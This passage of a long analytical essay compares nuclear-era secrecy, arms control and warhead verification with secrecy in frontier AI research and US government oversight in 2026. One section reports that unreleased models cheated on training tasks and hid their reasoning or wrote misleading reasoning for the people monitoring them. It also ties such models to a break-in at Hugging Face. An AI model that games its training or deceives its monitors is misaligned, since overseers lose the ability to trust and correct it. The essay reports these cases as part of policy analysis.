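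Stolen information still helped some countries. The engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and they gave Pakistan's programme a start. Libya later bought designs and parts from Khan's network, but it lacked the engineers and had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. Reason's *The Secrecy Charade*, an opinion article, similarly argues that a bomb needs a team of gifted experts and $20–30 million, which would be hard to hide.

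These cases fit the task force's view that practical skill is harder to acquire than scientific knowledge. But like the independent hydrogen bomb programmes, they also show that secrecy about manufacturing only delays a determined country.

### Security by achievement

In November 1945 the physicist Louis Ridenour described two ways to stay ahead of an enemy. A country can advance faster than its rivals, which he called "security by achievement", or deny them what it knows, which he called "security by concealment". Vannevar Bush, the wartime research chief, wrote the same year that the United States would make faster progress by spreading its knowledge than by keeping it restricted. Quist also quotes a 1946 report on the war effort, which said that "the best security lies in speed, in achievement, rather than in secrecy". According to the report, enemy scientists often discovered closely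 guarded techniques independently, and secrecy had merely slowed American production. Quist took the passage from a speech that did not fully identify the report, so the evidence behind it is hard to check.

The choice can be written as a small calculation. Let L be the lead without secrecy, in months: the date when the rival would succeed minus the date when the owner would. If secrecy delays the rival by d months and slows the owner by s months, the new lead is

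$$L' = L + d - s$$

If secrecy delays the rival by six months (d = 6) and slows the owner by two (s = 2), it adds four months to the owner's lead. If a leak cuts the rival's delay to one month (d = 1), the owner has still been slowed by two, so its lead is a month shorter than if it had published.

A government has to choose before it knows whether a leak will happen. If the probability of a leak is q, the expected change in the lead is

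$$6(1-q)+1\times q-2 = 4-5q$$

With these invented numbers, secrecy does more good than harm on average unless the chance of a leak is above 80 per cent. Showing that a leak is likely therefore doesn't settle whether to keep research secret, though advocates of openness sometimes write as if it did.

How long the secrecy lasts also matters, because a single secret can delay a rival only once, while the rules protecting it may slow its owner every year. If the rules slow the owner by two months a year and the secret delays the rival by six months in total, the owner has a net gain of four months after the first year, nothing after the third, and a net loss of two months after the fourth. This supports the task force's proposal for automatic expiry dates. An owner who keeps making new discoveries can delay the rival again, but each new delay has to be at least as long as the time the owner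 loses to the rules.

No historical case gives reliable values for both d and s. For the Manhattan Project, the late adoption of the Navy's enrichment method suggests that secrecy delayed the project by at least some weeks. The gain against Germany was small if Park and colleagues are right about graphite. But secrecy also kept Germany from learning how large the American effort was, and nobody knows how Hitler's government would have reacted to that knowledge. Against the Soviet Union, a fully effective system might have gained the two or three years in Holloway's estimate, but spies took away most of that gain.

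The calculation also leaves out how urgently the owner needs the technology. With d = 6 and s = 2, the owner has a longer lead but still finishes two months later. The calculation doesn't count uncorrected safety errors or the loss of public trust either.

Openness by one side is less attractive than openness by both. Seitz and Wigner warned against giving without getting anything back after a 1955 conference in Geneva, where American and Soviet scientists exchanged information on nuclear energy. In the formula, an owner who publishes alone gives up d and gets back s, so it loses whenever d is larger than s. Only a rival who also publishes can make up for that loss, by speeding up the owner's work.

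Yet Seitz's 1970 task force, which consulted Wigner, reported that some of its members thought the country might gain more than it lost from complete openness, "unilaterally, if necessary", because an open society would make better use of the information. The task force agreed that the proposal was impractical at the time. It is unclear from the report whether Seitz had changed his mind.

### The weapon of openness

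Kantrowitz (1989), a physicist and engineer who had led an industrial research laboratory, made the most ambitious case for relying on achievement rather than secrecy. He argued that an open society gains more from publishing its research than its enemies do, borrowing Niels Bohr's phrase "weapon of openness."

Much of Kantrowitz's argument concerns the difference between ordinary errors and "cherished" ones. Anyone can correct an ordinary error without embarrassing someone powerful, but somebody's reputation, budget or political position depends on a cherished error, so correcting it means a fight. In open science the two sides argue in journals and at meetings, where evidence counts for a lot. In a secret project, he thought, the dispute almost inevitably becomes political and the stronger side wins. The X-ray laser affair fits this description fairly well, since the laboratory's director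 kept a subordinate's written objections from reaching officials.

Kantrowitz conceded that secrecy can work for a short time. People who join a new organisation in an emergency bring the habits of open science and may not tolerate colleagues who use secrecy to advance their careers. He expected those habits to decay, and was convinced that the United States would have done much worse if it had entered the Second World War with a long-established secrecy system. As a remedy, he proposed small, unclassified research programmes with no connection to the secret ones. They would give the public reliable science on disputed questions, such as whether an enemy could defeat a missile defence, without revealing what the government had decided to build.

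His evidence is thin. He observed that technology had advanced fastest in the most open societies, but those societies were also rich, commercial and well educated. He offered no measurements showing that secret organisations get worse with age. The weapons laboratories had been working in secret for more than 70 years when the National Academies judged their peer review mostly healthy in 2015. Companies also develop many successful products in secret, but they have customers and competitors who expose their mistakes. A secret government project may have neither, so the companies' success only partly counters his argument.

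Cryptography was Kantrowitz's main example. A former director of the NSA had objected to open research because a handful of mathematicians might reveal methods that other countries' secret agencies would miss. Kantrowitz replied that if open researchers could find what foreign agencies missed, they could also find what the NSA had missed. About a year later, Biham and Shamir published differential cryptanalysis. Their work showed that open researchers could match a secret agency, but the NSA had known the method since the 1970s.

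## Did secrecy make international agreements harder to reach and check?

Governments that hide their weapons from one another may misjudge each other's arsenals, fail to agree on limits, or agree on limits that neither side can check. The clearest examples of misjudgement come from the 1950s, because spy satellites later showed how wrong the American estimates had been.

### The bomber and missile gaps

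At an air show in Moscow in July 1955, Western observers counted far more long-range bombers than they expected. By the usual account, the Soviet air force had flown the same few planes past the crowd more than once. Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) calls such displays "deterrence on the cheap". Many Americans came to fear that the Soviet Union would soon have more bombers than the United States.

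The U-2, a secret high-altitude spy plane, let the CIA check its estimates. According to the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)*, its first flights over the Soviet bloc, in June and July 1956, covered nine bomber bases and found none of the new planes. The CIA lowered its estimates that November but could not say why. According to the C&E Museum, some members of Congress who did not know the U-2 existed suspected that either the old figures had been inflated to win money for the Air Force or the White House had ordered lower ones to save money.

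A similar scare over missiles followed. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, soon boasted of mass production. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, blame the "missile gap" on Soviet secrecy and bluffing, but also on thin American intelligence and biased analysis. In 1960 the US Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large threat, expected about 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. The true number was four, according to Day, in *Of myths and missiles*.

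The estimates stayed high for so long because doubters had to prove that the extra missiles did not exist. U-2s could photograph only part of the Soviet Union, so Air Force analysts could always argue that the missiles were somewhere else. By September 1961, satellites had covered enough of the likely sites for all but one of the intelligence agencies to accept a much lower figure. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had reported that spring that Khrushchev was bluffing.

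The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* recounts that Khrushchev told his son the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. Americans did believe in it, and the United States started or accelerated about a dozen weapons programmes after the Soviet successes of 1957. Soviet secrecy therefore helped to produce the American lead that Khrushchev was trying to hide. But secrecy doesn't fully explain the mistaken belief in a missile gap. American officials often compared the number of missiles the Soviet Union could build with the number the United States planned to build, which would have been misleading even with better intelligence.

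### What voters could know in 1960

John Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. The Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane on 1 May 1960, and President Eisenhower admitted the flights that month. The need to keep the U-2 secret therefore cannot fully explain why Eisenhower and Vice President Nixon, Kennedy's opponent, did not rebut him, though that is the usual explanation, which History News Network repeats.

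Kennedy also knew more than the story suggests. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, briefed him on Soviet missiles in July. A CIA history, the National Security Archive's *Into Politics With Kennedy and Johnson*, finds that Dulles kept close to the official estimates, which were alarming enough to support Kennedy's case. When Kennedy asked how American missiles compared, Dulles referred him to the Pentagon. In September Kennedy asked what might replace the U-2 and got only a general answer. The first successful spy satellite had flown in August, but the new system didn't supply much useful imagery until December.

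In October 1960 the government could not have proved that there was no missile gap, but it could have shown how weak the evidence for one was. The estimates rested on a few test flights and rough guesses about factory capacity. That evidence stayed secret while the Air Force's most frightening conclusions leaked to the press. Claims about the X-ray laser also leaked to outsiders who could not see the data.

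Secrecy misled voters more directly over Cuba. Kennedy's staff called for helping Cuban exiles overthrow Fidel Castro, and Nixon knew the administration was already planning to do this. He attacked the idea in a televised debate as dangerously irresponsible, by his own account to protect the operation.

### Bohr's open world

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought secrecy would cause an arms race, and tried to prevent one before the first atomic bomb existed. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating on international control. In his memorandum for Roosevelt, Bohr called for a complete exchange of information and cooperation between scientists, but did not say how countries would inspect one another or dispose of their weapons (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

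Bohr reasoned that each government would assume the worst about work it could not see, and would arm itself in response. He thought an early offer of information would give away little, because others would learn the science anyway, and would be more convincing if it came before the bomb could serve as a threat. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that September to keep the project secret and to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Bohr made his case publicly in 1950, in an open letter to the United Nations calling for an "open world".

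Stalin already knew about the Manhattan Project from his spies, so telling him about it, as Bohr proposed, would have given away little. But knowing about it had not made him more willing to cooperate, which makes Bohr's proposal look less promising. An official approach might have affected him differently from a spy's report, although nothing in his later conduct suggests that it would have changed his mind about building a bomb.

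### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a group of American advisers led by Robert Oppenheimer proposed giving a United Nations authority control of all uranium and every dangerous nuclear plant. They did not trust inspectors to police national programmes. If the authority alone could operate such plants, any national plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what the plant was for.

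Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had appointed to negotiate, presented a harsher version to the United Nations in June. It would punish violators swiftly and remove the Security Council veto in atomic matters. It would also begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States kept its bombs until a late stage. Five days later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. The United Nations commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

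Zaidi and Dafoe find that secrecy damaged the American side's thinking. General Groves, who controlled the information, believed the Soviet Union would need many years to build a bomb, and he persuaded Truman of this. Vannevar Bush and his colleague James Conant had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules stifled the argument. The first Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. Military planners did not know how many bombs their country had. One plan from January 1946 called for 196, but the United States still had only about seven at the end of that year.

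Groves's estimate probably weakened American support for international control, because an official who expected a long monopoly had less reason to give it up. Zaidi and Dafoe are more cautious about trust between the two governments, saying only that secrecy may have contributed to the lack of it. They also think better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the negotiations.

The main rival explanation is that neither government wanted an agreement the other could accept. Stalin already had a crash programme to build a bomb. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, David Holloway quotes Gromyko as saying 40 years later that Stalin would never have given it up and "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". OSTI recounts that a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies "without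 any interference or control from the outside". Soviet negotiators accepted the principle of international inspection that autumn, after one of their scientific advisers warned that opposing it made their position look weak, but Holloway doubts that this meant they expected or wanted an agreement.

This explanation is more convincing than one based on secrecy alone, but the two overlap. The Soviet Union was weaker, and one of its few advantages was that Americans did not know where its mines and plants were. Inspectors would have had to see enough to rule out a hidden bomb programme, and what they saw could have served as a target list. No inspection scheme can satisfy both sides if one needs to know more than the other can safely reveal.

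*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. Both superpowers still guarded their weapon designs closely when they signed it, so secrecy did not prevent agreement once their interests were similar enough.

### Checking a warhead without seeing it

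The first limits on Soviet and American long-range missiles, agreed in 1972, covered things that could be counted by satellite, such as missile silos. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its missiles from them, and neither had to admit inspectors. But satellites cannot show how many warheads are in a storage building, and by the 1990s both countries were dismantling thousands of warheads.

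Suppose a country presents a sealed container and says it will destroy the warhead inside. An inspector has to confirm that the warhead is real, since the country could otherwise destroy fakes and keep its weapons. Opening the container would reveal the design. Detectors outside it can pick up radiation from the warhead, but a detailed measurement may also reveal secrets, including how much nuclear material the warhead contains. National law protects this information, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping other states make weapons, so the country cannot simply show the information to an international inspector.

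An information barrier is meant to solve this problem by putting a computer between the detector and the inspector. The computer analyses the full measurement, compares it with limits both sides have agreed, and shows only a green or a red light. For example, green might mean the container holds more than a certain amount of weapons-grade plutonium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a comparable check on AI chips, which would show an auditor whether a chip was in use but not what it was computing.

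The two sides then have to trust the computer. If the warhead's owner built the computer, the inspector will worry that a hidden switch can turn the light green. If the inspector built it, the owner will worry that it secretly stores the measurements. The inspector cannot take the computer apart after using it, because it may still contain secrets.

One answer is to make several identical machines and let the inspector choose. Suppose the owner supplies n machines and has rigged k of them. The inspector picks one at random to use and m of the others to take apart. The trick works only if the machine in use is rigged and the dismantled ones are not, which has the probability

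$$\frac{k}{n}\times\frac{\binom{n-k}{m}}{\binom{n-1}{m}}$$

If there are ten machines and the inspector dismantles one, the owner's best choice is to rig five, and the trick works 28 per cent of the time. If the inspector dismantles four, the owner does best to rig two and succeeds 11 per cent of the time. Dismantling nine lowers this only to 10 per cent, so after four, building extra machines would help more than dismantling more of the ten. The calculation assumes that taking a machine apart always reveals tampering, which is optimistic for modern electronics.

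A green light also doesn't prove that an item is a warhead, because a lump of plutonium could pass the same test. Inspectors can instead compare each item with a genuine warhead, but they first need some way to establish that that warhead is real. Seals and cameras can help by tracking a weapon from a missile to the dismantling plant.

In September 1996, the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to find a way for the agency to monitor material from dismantled weapons while its shape and composition stayed secret. American laboratories built prototypes with information barriers and showed them to Russian specialists, and lawyers drafted a model agreement. The three parties declared the work complete in September 2002, but neither country then signed an agreement to put its material under the system.

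Secrecy made the task much harder, but it does not seem to have finally ended the project. The prototypes worked well enough to demonstrate, and the unsettled questions included how much material each country would submit and for how long. By 2002 both countries also had new presidents who were less interested in the project. Still, the three parties might have finished while the politics were more favourable if they had not needed six years to find a way around the secrets.

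A simpler exchange of information had already failed. In 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that their governments would share data on their stockpiles. The Atomic Energy Act required a formal agreement before American officials could hand over Restricted Data. Russia broke off the talks in late 1995.

### When rivals shared information

Governments have sometimes released selected information to rivals without opening their weapons programmes. In August 1955 about 1,400 delegates from 73 countries met in Geneva to discuss peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Scientists from several countries compared basic measurements they had made separately in secret and found that they agreed closely. Both sides therefore already knew much of what the governments had been hiding from one another. The conference improved relations between scientists and probably helped the IAEA, which began work in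 1957, although negotiations to create the agency had started earlier. But at the conference French chemists also published methods for recovering plutonium from used reactor fuel, which could help a country that wanted weapons.

A second meeting in Geneva, from 1 July to 21 August 1958, produced more specific results. That summer, as American and British weapon scientists began sharing designs, experts from eight countries on both sides of the Cold War studied whether a ban on nuclear tests could be policed. They concluded that about 170 monitoring stations on land and ten ships, along with some inspections, could detect all but small explosions. The day after the meeting ended, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year and negotiate a ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing that autumn for almost three years.

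The experts' agreement did not last. The evidence on underground explosions came mainly from one American test in 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission first said that instruments could detect it only 250 miles away, then admitted the distance was 2,300 miles after the journalist I. F. Stone challenged the figure. In January 1959 the United States presented data from newer tests, which suggested small underground explosions would be harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Soviet negotiators suspected the Americans were looking for a way out of the agreement. They could not easily check this because the Americans had chosen which results to release and when.

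The dispute then turned to inspections. The United States wanted several visits a year to places where instruments had picked up suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered two or three, and feared that the inspectors would be spies. In 1963 the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect tests from a distance, and left underground testing legal. This is some of the better evidence that secrecy limited an agreement, although American weapons laboratories also wanted to keep testing and lobbied against a full ban.

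Rivals can share ideas for making weapons safer, too. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent their use without a code. A Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech in December 1962, partly because he hoped the Soviet Union would adopt similar controls. The principle was simple enough to explain without revealing how an American weapon worked.

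More complicated safety measures are harder to share. Hatz summarises a 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding, who compared American attempts to cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. Engineers often have to work side by side to pass on a complex system, and each side then risks exposing details of its own weapons. American and Chinese weapons laboratories held exchanges in the 1990s, but these ended after a congressional committee accused China of nuclear spying in 1999.

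Cooperation with the Soviet Union went further. In August and September 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. Their governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of underground tests but had not ratified it, partly because the United States doubted that it could check Soviet compliance. The treaty came into force in December 1990, after the two sides agreed on stronger checks.

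Some of the scientists who met in 1988 worked together after the Soviet Union collapsed. The directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other's sites in February 1992. From 1994 the laboratories cooperated on protecting Russian nuclear material, installing fences, radiation detectors and better accounting systems. The work required access to closed sites but not to weapon designs. Nobody can count the thefts it prevented. The cooperation depended on American money and on Russia's weakness at the time, and Russia ended most of it at the end of 2014, after annexing Crimea.

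### Secrecy during negotiations

Governments sometimes need secrecy to reach an agreement. A leader who makes an offer in public may look weak if the other side refuses it. Zaidi and Dafoe, who are mostly critical of secrecy, cite President Nixon's approach to China and the talks that led to the Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestinians as examples. They also mention the Korean War, when the United States and the Soviet Union avoided escalation partly by keeping quiet about the fighting between them.

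Private talks can also leave out the people who would notice a mistake. In 1971 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, negotiated with the Soviet ambassador without telling the official American delegation. He agreed to a framework that left it unclear whether the limits would cover missiles on submarines. Gerard Smith, who led the delegation, later complained that his specialists could have warned Kissinger about the problem.

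Secrecy about a bargain can mislead people long after the talks end. In October 1962 Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba after Kennedy promised publicly not to invade the island and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers hid the promise about Turkey for about two decades. In the meantime, many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union had backed down only because the United States stood firm.

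## How closed is frontier AI research, and who is closing it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models and the research behind them. No American law makes this research secret from the moment it exists, the way the Atomic Energy Act does for some nuclear research. Private companies do nearly all of the work, and they alone decided what to publish until 2026, when the US government began to make some of those decisions too.

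### What companies stopped publishing

OpenAI's 2020 paper on its language model GPT-3 gave the model's size, the mix of text it was trained on and the amount of computing used to train it. The company's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave none of these and did not describe the training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of such models as its reasons.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to measure this kind of closure since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items, such as whether a company names its main sources of data.

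| Edition | Companies scored | Average out of 100 | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public material |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports the companies sent in |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, public material for six |

The fall in the average score after 2024 is hard to interpret. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary from Stanford's institute for AI, points out that the criteria changed in 2025. The researchers also added some secretive companies, including xAI, which scored 14. The 2024 average was high because the request for reports led companies to release new information on about 17 items each. The average barely changed between the first edition and the third. The index is therefore better evidence that AI companies disclose little than that they disclose less every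 year.

Some companies did become more secretive, though. Mistral lost 37 points between 2024 and 2025, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost 2 to 6. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025. Even AI21 Labs, one of the most open, stopped disclosing how much computing and energy it used for training.

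Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing behind their models, and how people use the models after release. They published many test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a model scored well because it is capable or because it had already seen the answers.

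A developer can publish its model's weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone who has them run the model, and still disclose little about its research. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released weights but averaged only 30 points, while IBM, which also released weights, scored 95. IBM's example shows that a company can disclose far more and stay in business, but IBM sells mainly to other businesses and was not competing to build the most capable model. Wan and colleagues suspect that the largest American developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to seek a high one.

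The index covers what companies disclose about their main products, so it cannot show whether their scientists publish fewer papers than they used to. It also gives little information about how long a method stays secret. A company's trade secrets have no expiry date and last until a rival works them out, an employee takes them elsewhere or the company publishes them. The European Union and California have begun to require some disclosure about large models, but companies still decide whether to reveal most of their methods.

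### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also keep a whole model to itself. Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model before or without public release. It used to be mainly a step toward a product, but some employees now think the strongest models should stay internal.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. In internal tests, the models were hard or impossible to control. Some had learned to cheat on training tasks, and the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought researchers could solve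 these problems, some wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company has to manage the risks of training and using a model as well as releasing it. Its spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security, and might hold back again even to its own disadvantage.

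The employees were anonymous, and a company may benefit from a reputation for having a model too powerful to sell. 刘 (2026), in *模型太强而不敢发布*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, notes that some members of the public dismiss such warnings as marketing. But neither company disputed in its reply that the stronger models exist, and outsiders have seen some of what they can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Unreleased models were also behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outsiders mostly learn about internal models when a company announces a success or something goes wrong.

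Companies also have options between full release and internal use. In November OpenAI restricted its cybersecurity model to vetted users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). Some of the people Mills describes would go further and have companies keep their most capable models internal, while selling products built with those models for business, science or mathematics.

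In each case the company decides who may use the model and gives safety as its main reason. So far, secrecy about an internal model has tended to end when the company released that model or a better one. If companies stopped releasing their best models, outsiders would have only the companies' own descriptions of them.

### OpenAI's pretraining figures

The same debate led OpenAI to disclose internal measurements from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). They appeared in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November. According to 刘, this was the first time OpenAI had made any such figures public.

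Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If a passage has N tokens, and the model gave the i-th token a probability of pᵢ before seeing it, then

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value. The figures in the essay were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, so they must be on a different scale, probably a logarithm of perplexity. Pachocki reported that models with figures below about 0.8 began to make breakthroughs in cybersecurity and mathematics.

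Pachocki proposed the measure as one basis for common safety standards for all developers. He warned that once AI can fully improve itself, perplexity might fall faster than people's understanding of AI grows, and that a rapid series of basic advances in the field could begin as early as 2027. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was becoming much more open about its progress in pretraining and hoped the industry would agree on common limits.

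OpenAI gave up fairly little by disclosing this score, because rivals can learn from it how far the company has got but not how it got there. The score is also of limited use by itself, because it depends on the test passage and the units, and companies can compare their figures only if they measure them in the same way. Outsiders also have to trust that OpenAI measured its models correctly. Still, regular figures would give outsiders some warning of a jump in ability before a model's release, though OpenAI is under no obligation to keep publishing them.

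### Executive Order 14409

The government's part in this closure began openly, with the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The White House order covers cybersecurity, and most of it concerns protecting computer systems. One section creates a procedure for testing AI models:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for the cyber capabilities of AI models.
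2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA and White House officials. The order's wording seems to leave the same director to decide which models qualify.
3. A developer may ask the government to test a model, even one that is still under development.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.
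5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the public may have to wait longer. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that the section does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company might learn its result without seeing the whole test.

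The order's stated aim is to strengthen security without burdening the industry. It does not explain why the benchmark has to be classified. One plausible reason is that a detailed test of hacking ability could reveal which weaknesses the government knows about. Another is that developers could train their models to do well, or deliberately badly, on questions they had seen.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) observes that the order does not define a covered frontier model, and that the procedure will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in government systems could attract attackers. The order provides no new money.

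### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework, but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House would not disclose who else had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

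Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies had joined the programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In October the framework was still unpublished. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that the public did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Such a restriction would affect other countries too, because their governments may run their own safety tests.

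The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

The government also tests AI models through a civilian body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer. The lack of a transparency provision does not ban publishing the results, but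 it leaves the public with no assurance of seeing them.

It is unclear how voluntary the government's reviews are in practice. By July the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a "secret regulatory regime", though he thinks the government's approach is sensible. If his report is accurate, companies have less freedom to refuse than they appear to have under the order. But he does not name the models or explain what happened to them, so his report is hard to check.

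The two kinds of government secrecy may end differently. The benchmark should eventually reach a declassification date, like most secrets outside the nuclear category. The framework was never classified, so it has no such date and will stay hidden until officials change their minds, a court orders its release or somebody leaks it.

### The encryption weaknesses

In late 2026 the government's influence extended to research itself. Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. Powerful quantum computers could one day solve some of these problems, so engineers have already designed replacements based on different mathematics, called post-quantum cryptography.

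VandeHei reports private talks that summer in which Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it.

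Reuters gave the fullest account of the pause, based on two anonymous sources. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, reports that all three companies stopped AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic had been waiting since October, and Google's work nearly stopped in November. VandeHei is less sure that every company complied.

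On 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on two post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers replied that it needed far more computing power than existing attacks, which were already impractical. Two days later, the NSA urged organisations to replace vulnerable encryption immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA did not identify the companies or the algorithms, or say whether it was referring to anything beyond what was already public.

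Eight technology companies supported the NSA's warning, but on the same day the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Officials had withheld the details to avoid helping attackers, which also left people to guess. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, cybersecurity shares rose, and rumours circulated that AI had nearly solved P versus NP, the question of whether every answer that is easy to check is also easy to find.

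On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement to calm these fears. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These flaws lay in the mathematics and had always existed, so organisations would have to replace the affected methods. The weaknesses did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the attack Anthropic had published that week, and posed no immediate threat to the public.

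The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their public and internal models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause, and they defended research of this kind because cryptographers come to trust a system only after many attempts to break it have failed. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

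The next day, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much broader restrictions. These included requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, letting the NSA see significant results before anyone else, and limiting how far commercial users could search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. Governments often require clearances for secret contracts but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. One source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it, as can already happen with Restricted Data.

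On 8 December the NSA responded that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The agency said it was helping to protect AI companies from foreign spies targeting their technology and staff. But it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

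The evidence for a requested pause is fairly strong, although the NSA has not confirmed one. Several news organisations reported it independently, and the denial was too general to contradict them, since the NSA could believe it was not slowing AI as a whole while still asking for an exception in one field. Altman, speaking on a podcast, called encryption "a little bit of special case" and accepted that the government should decide who sees such work and when, but he did not describe the request.

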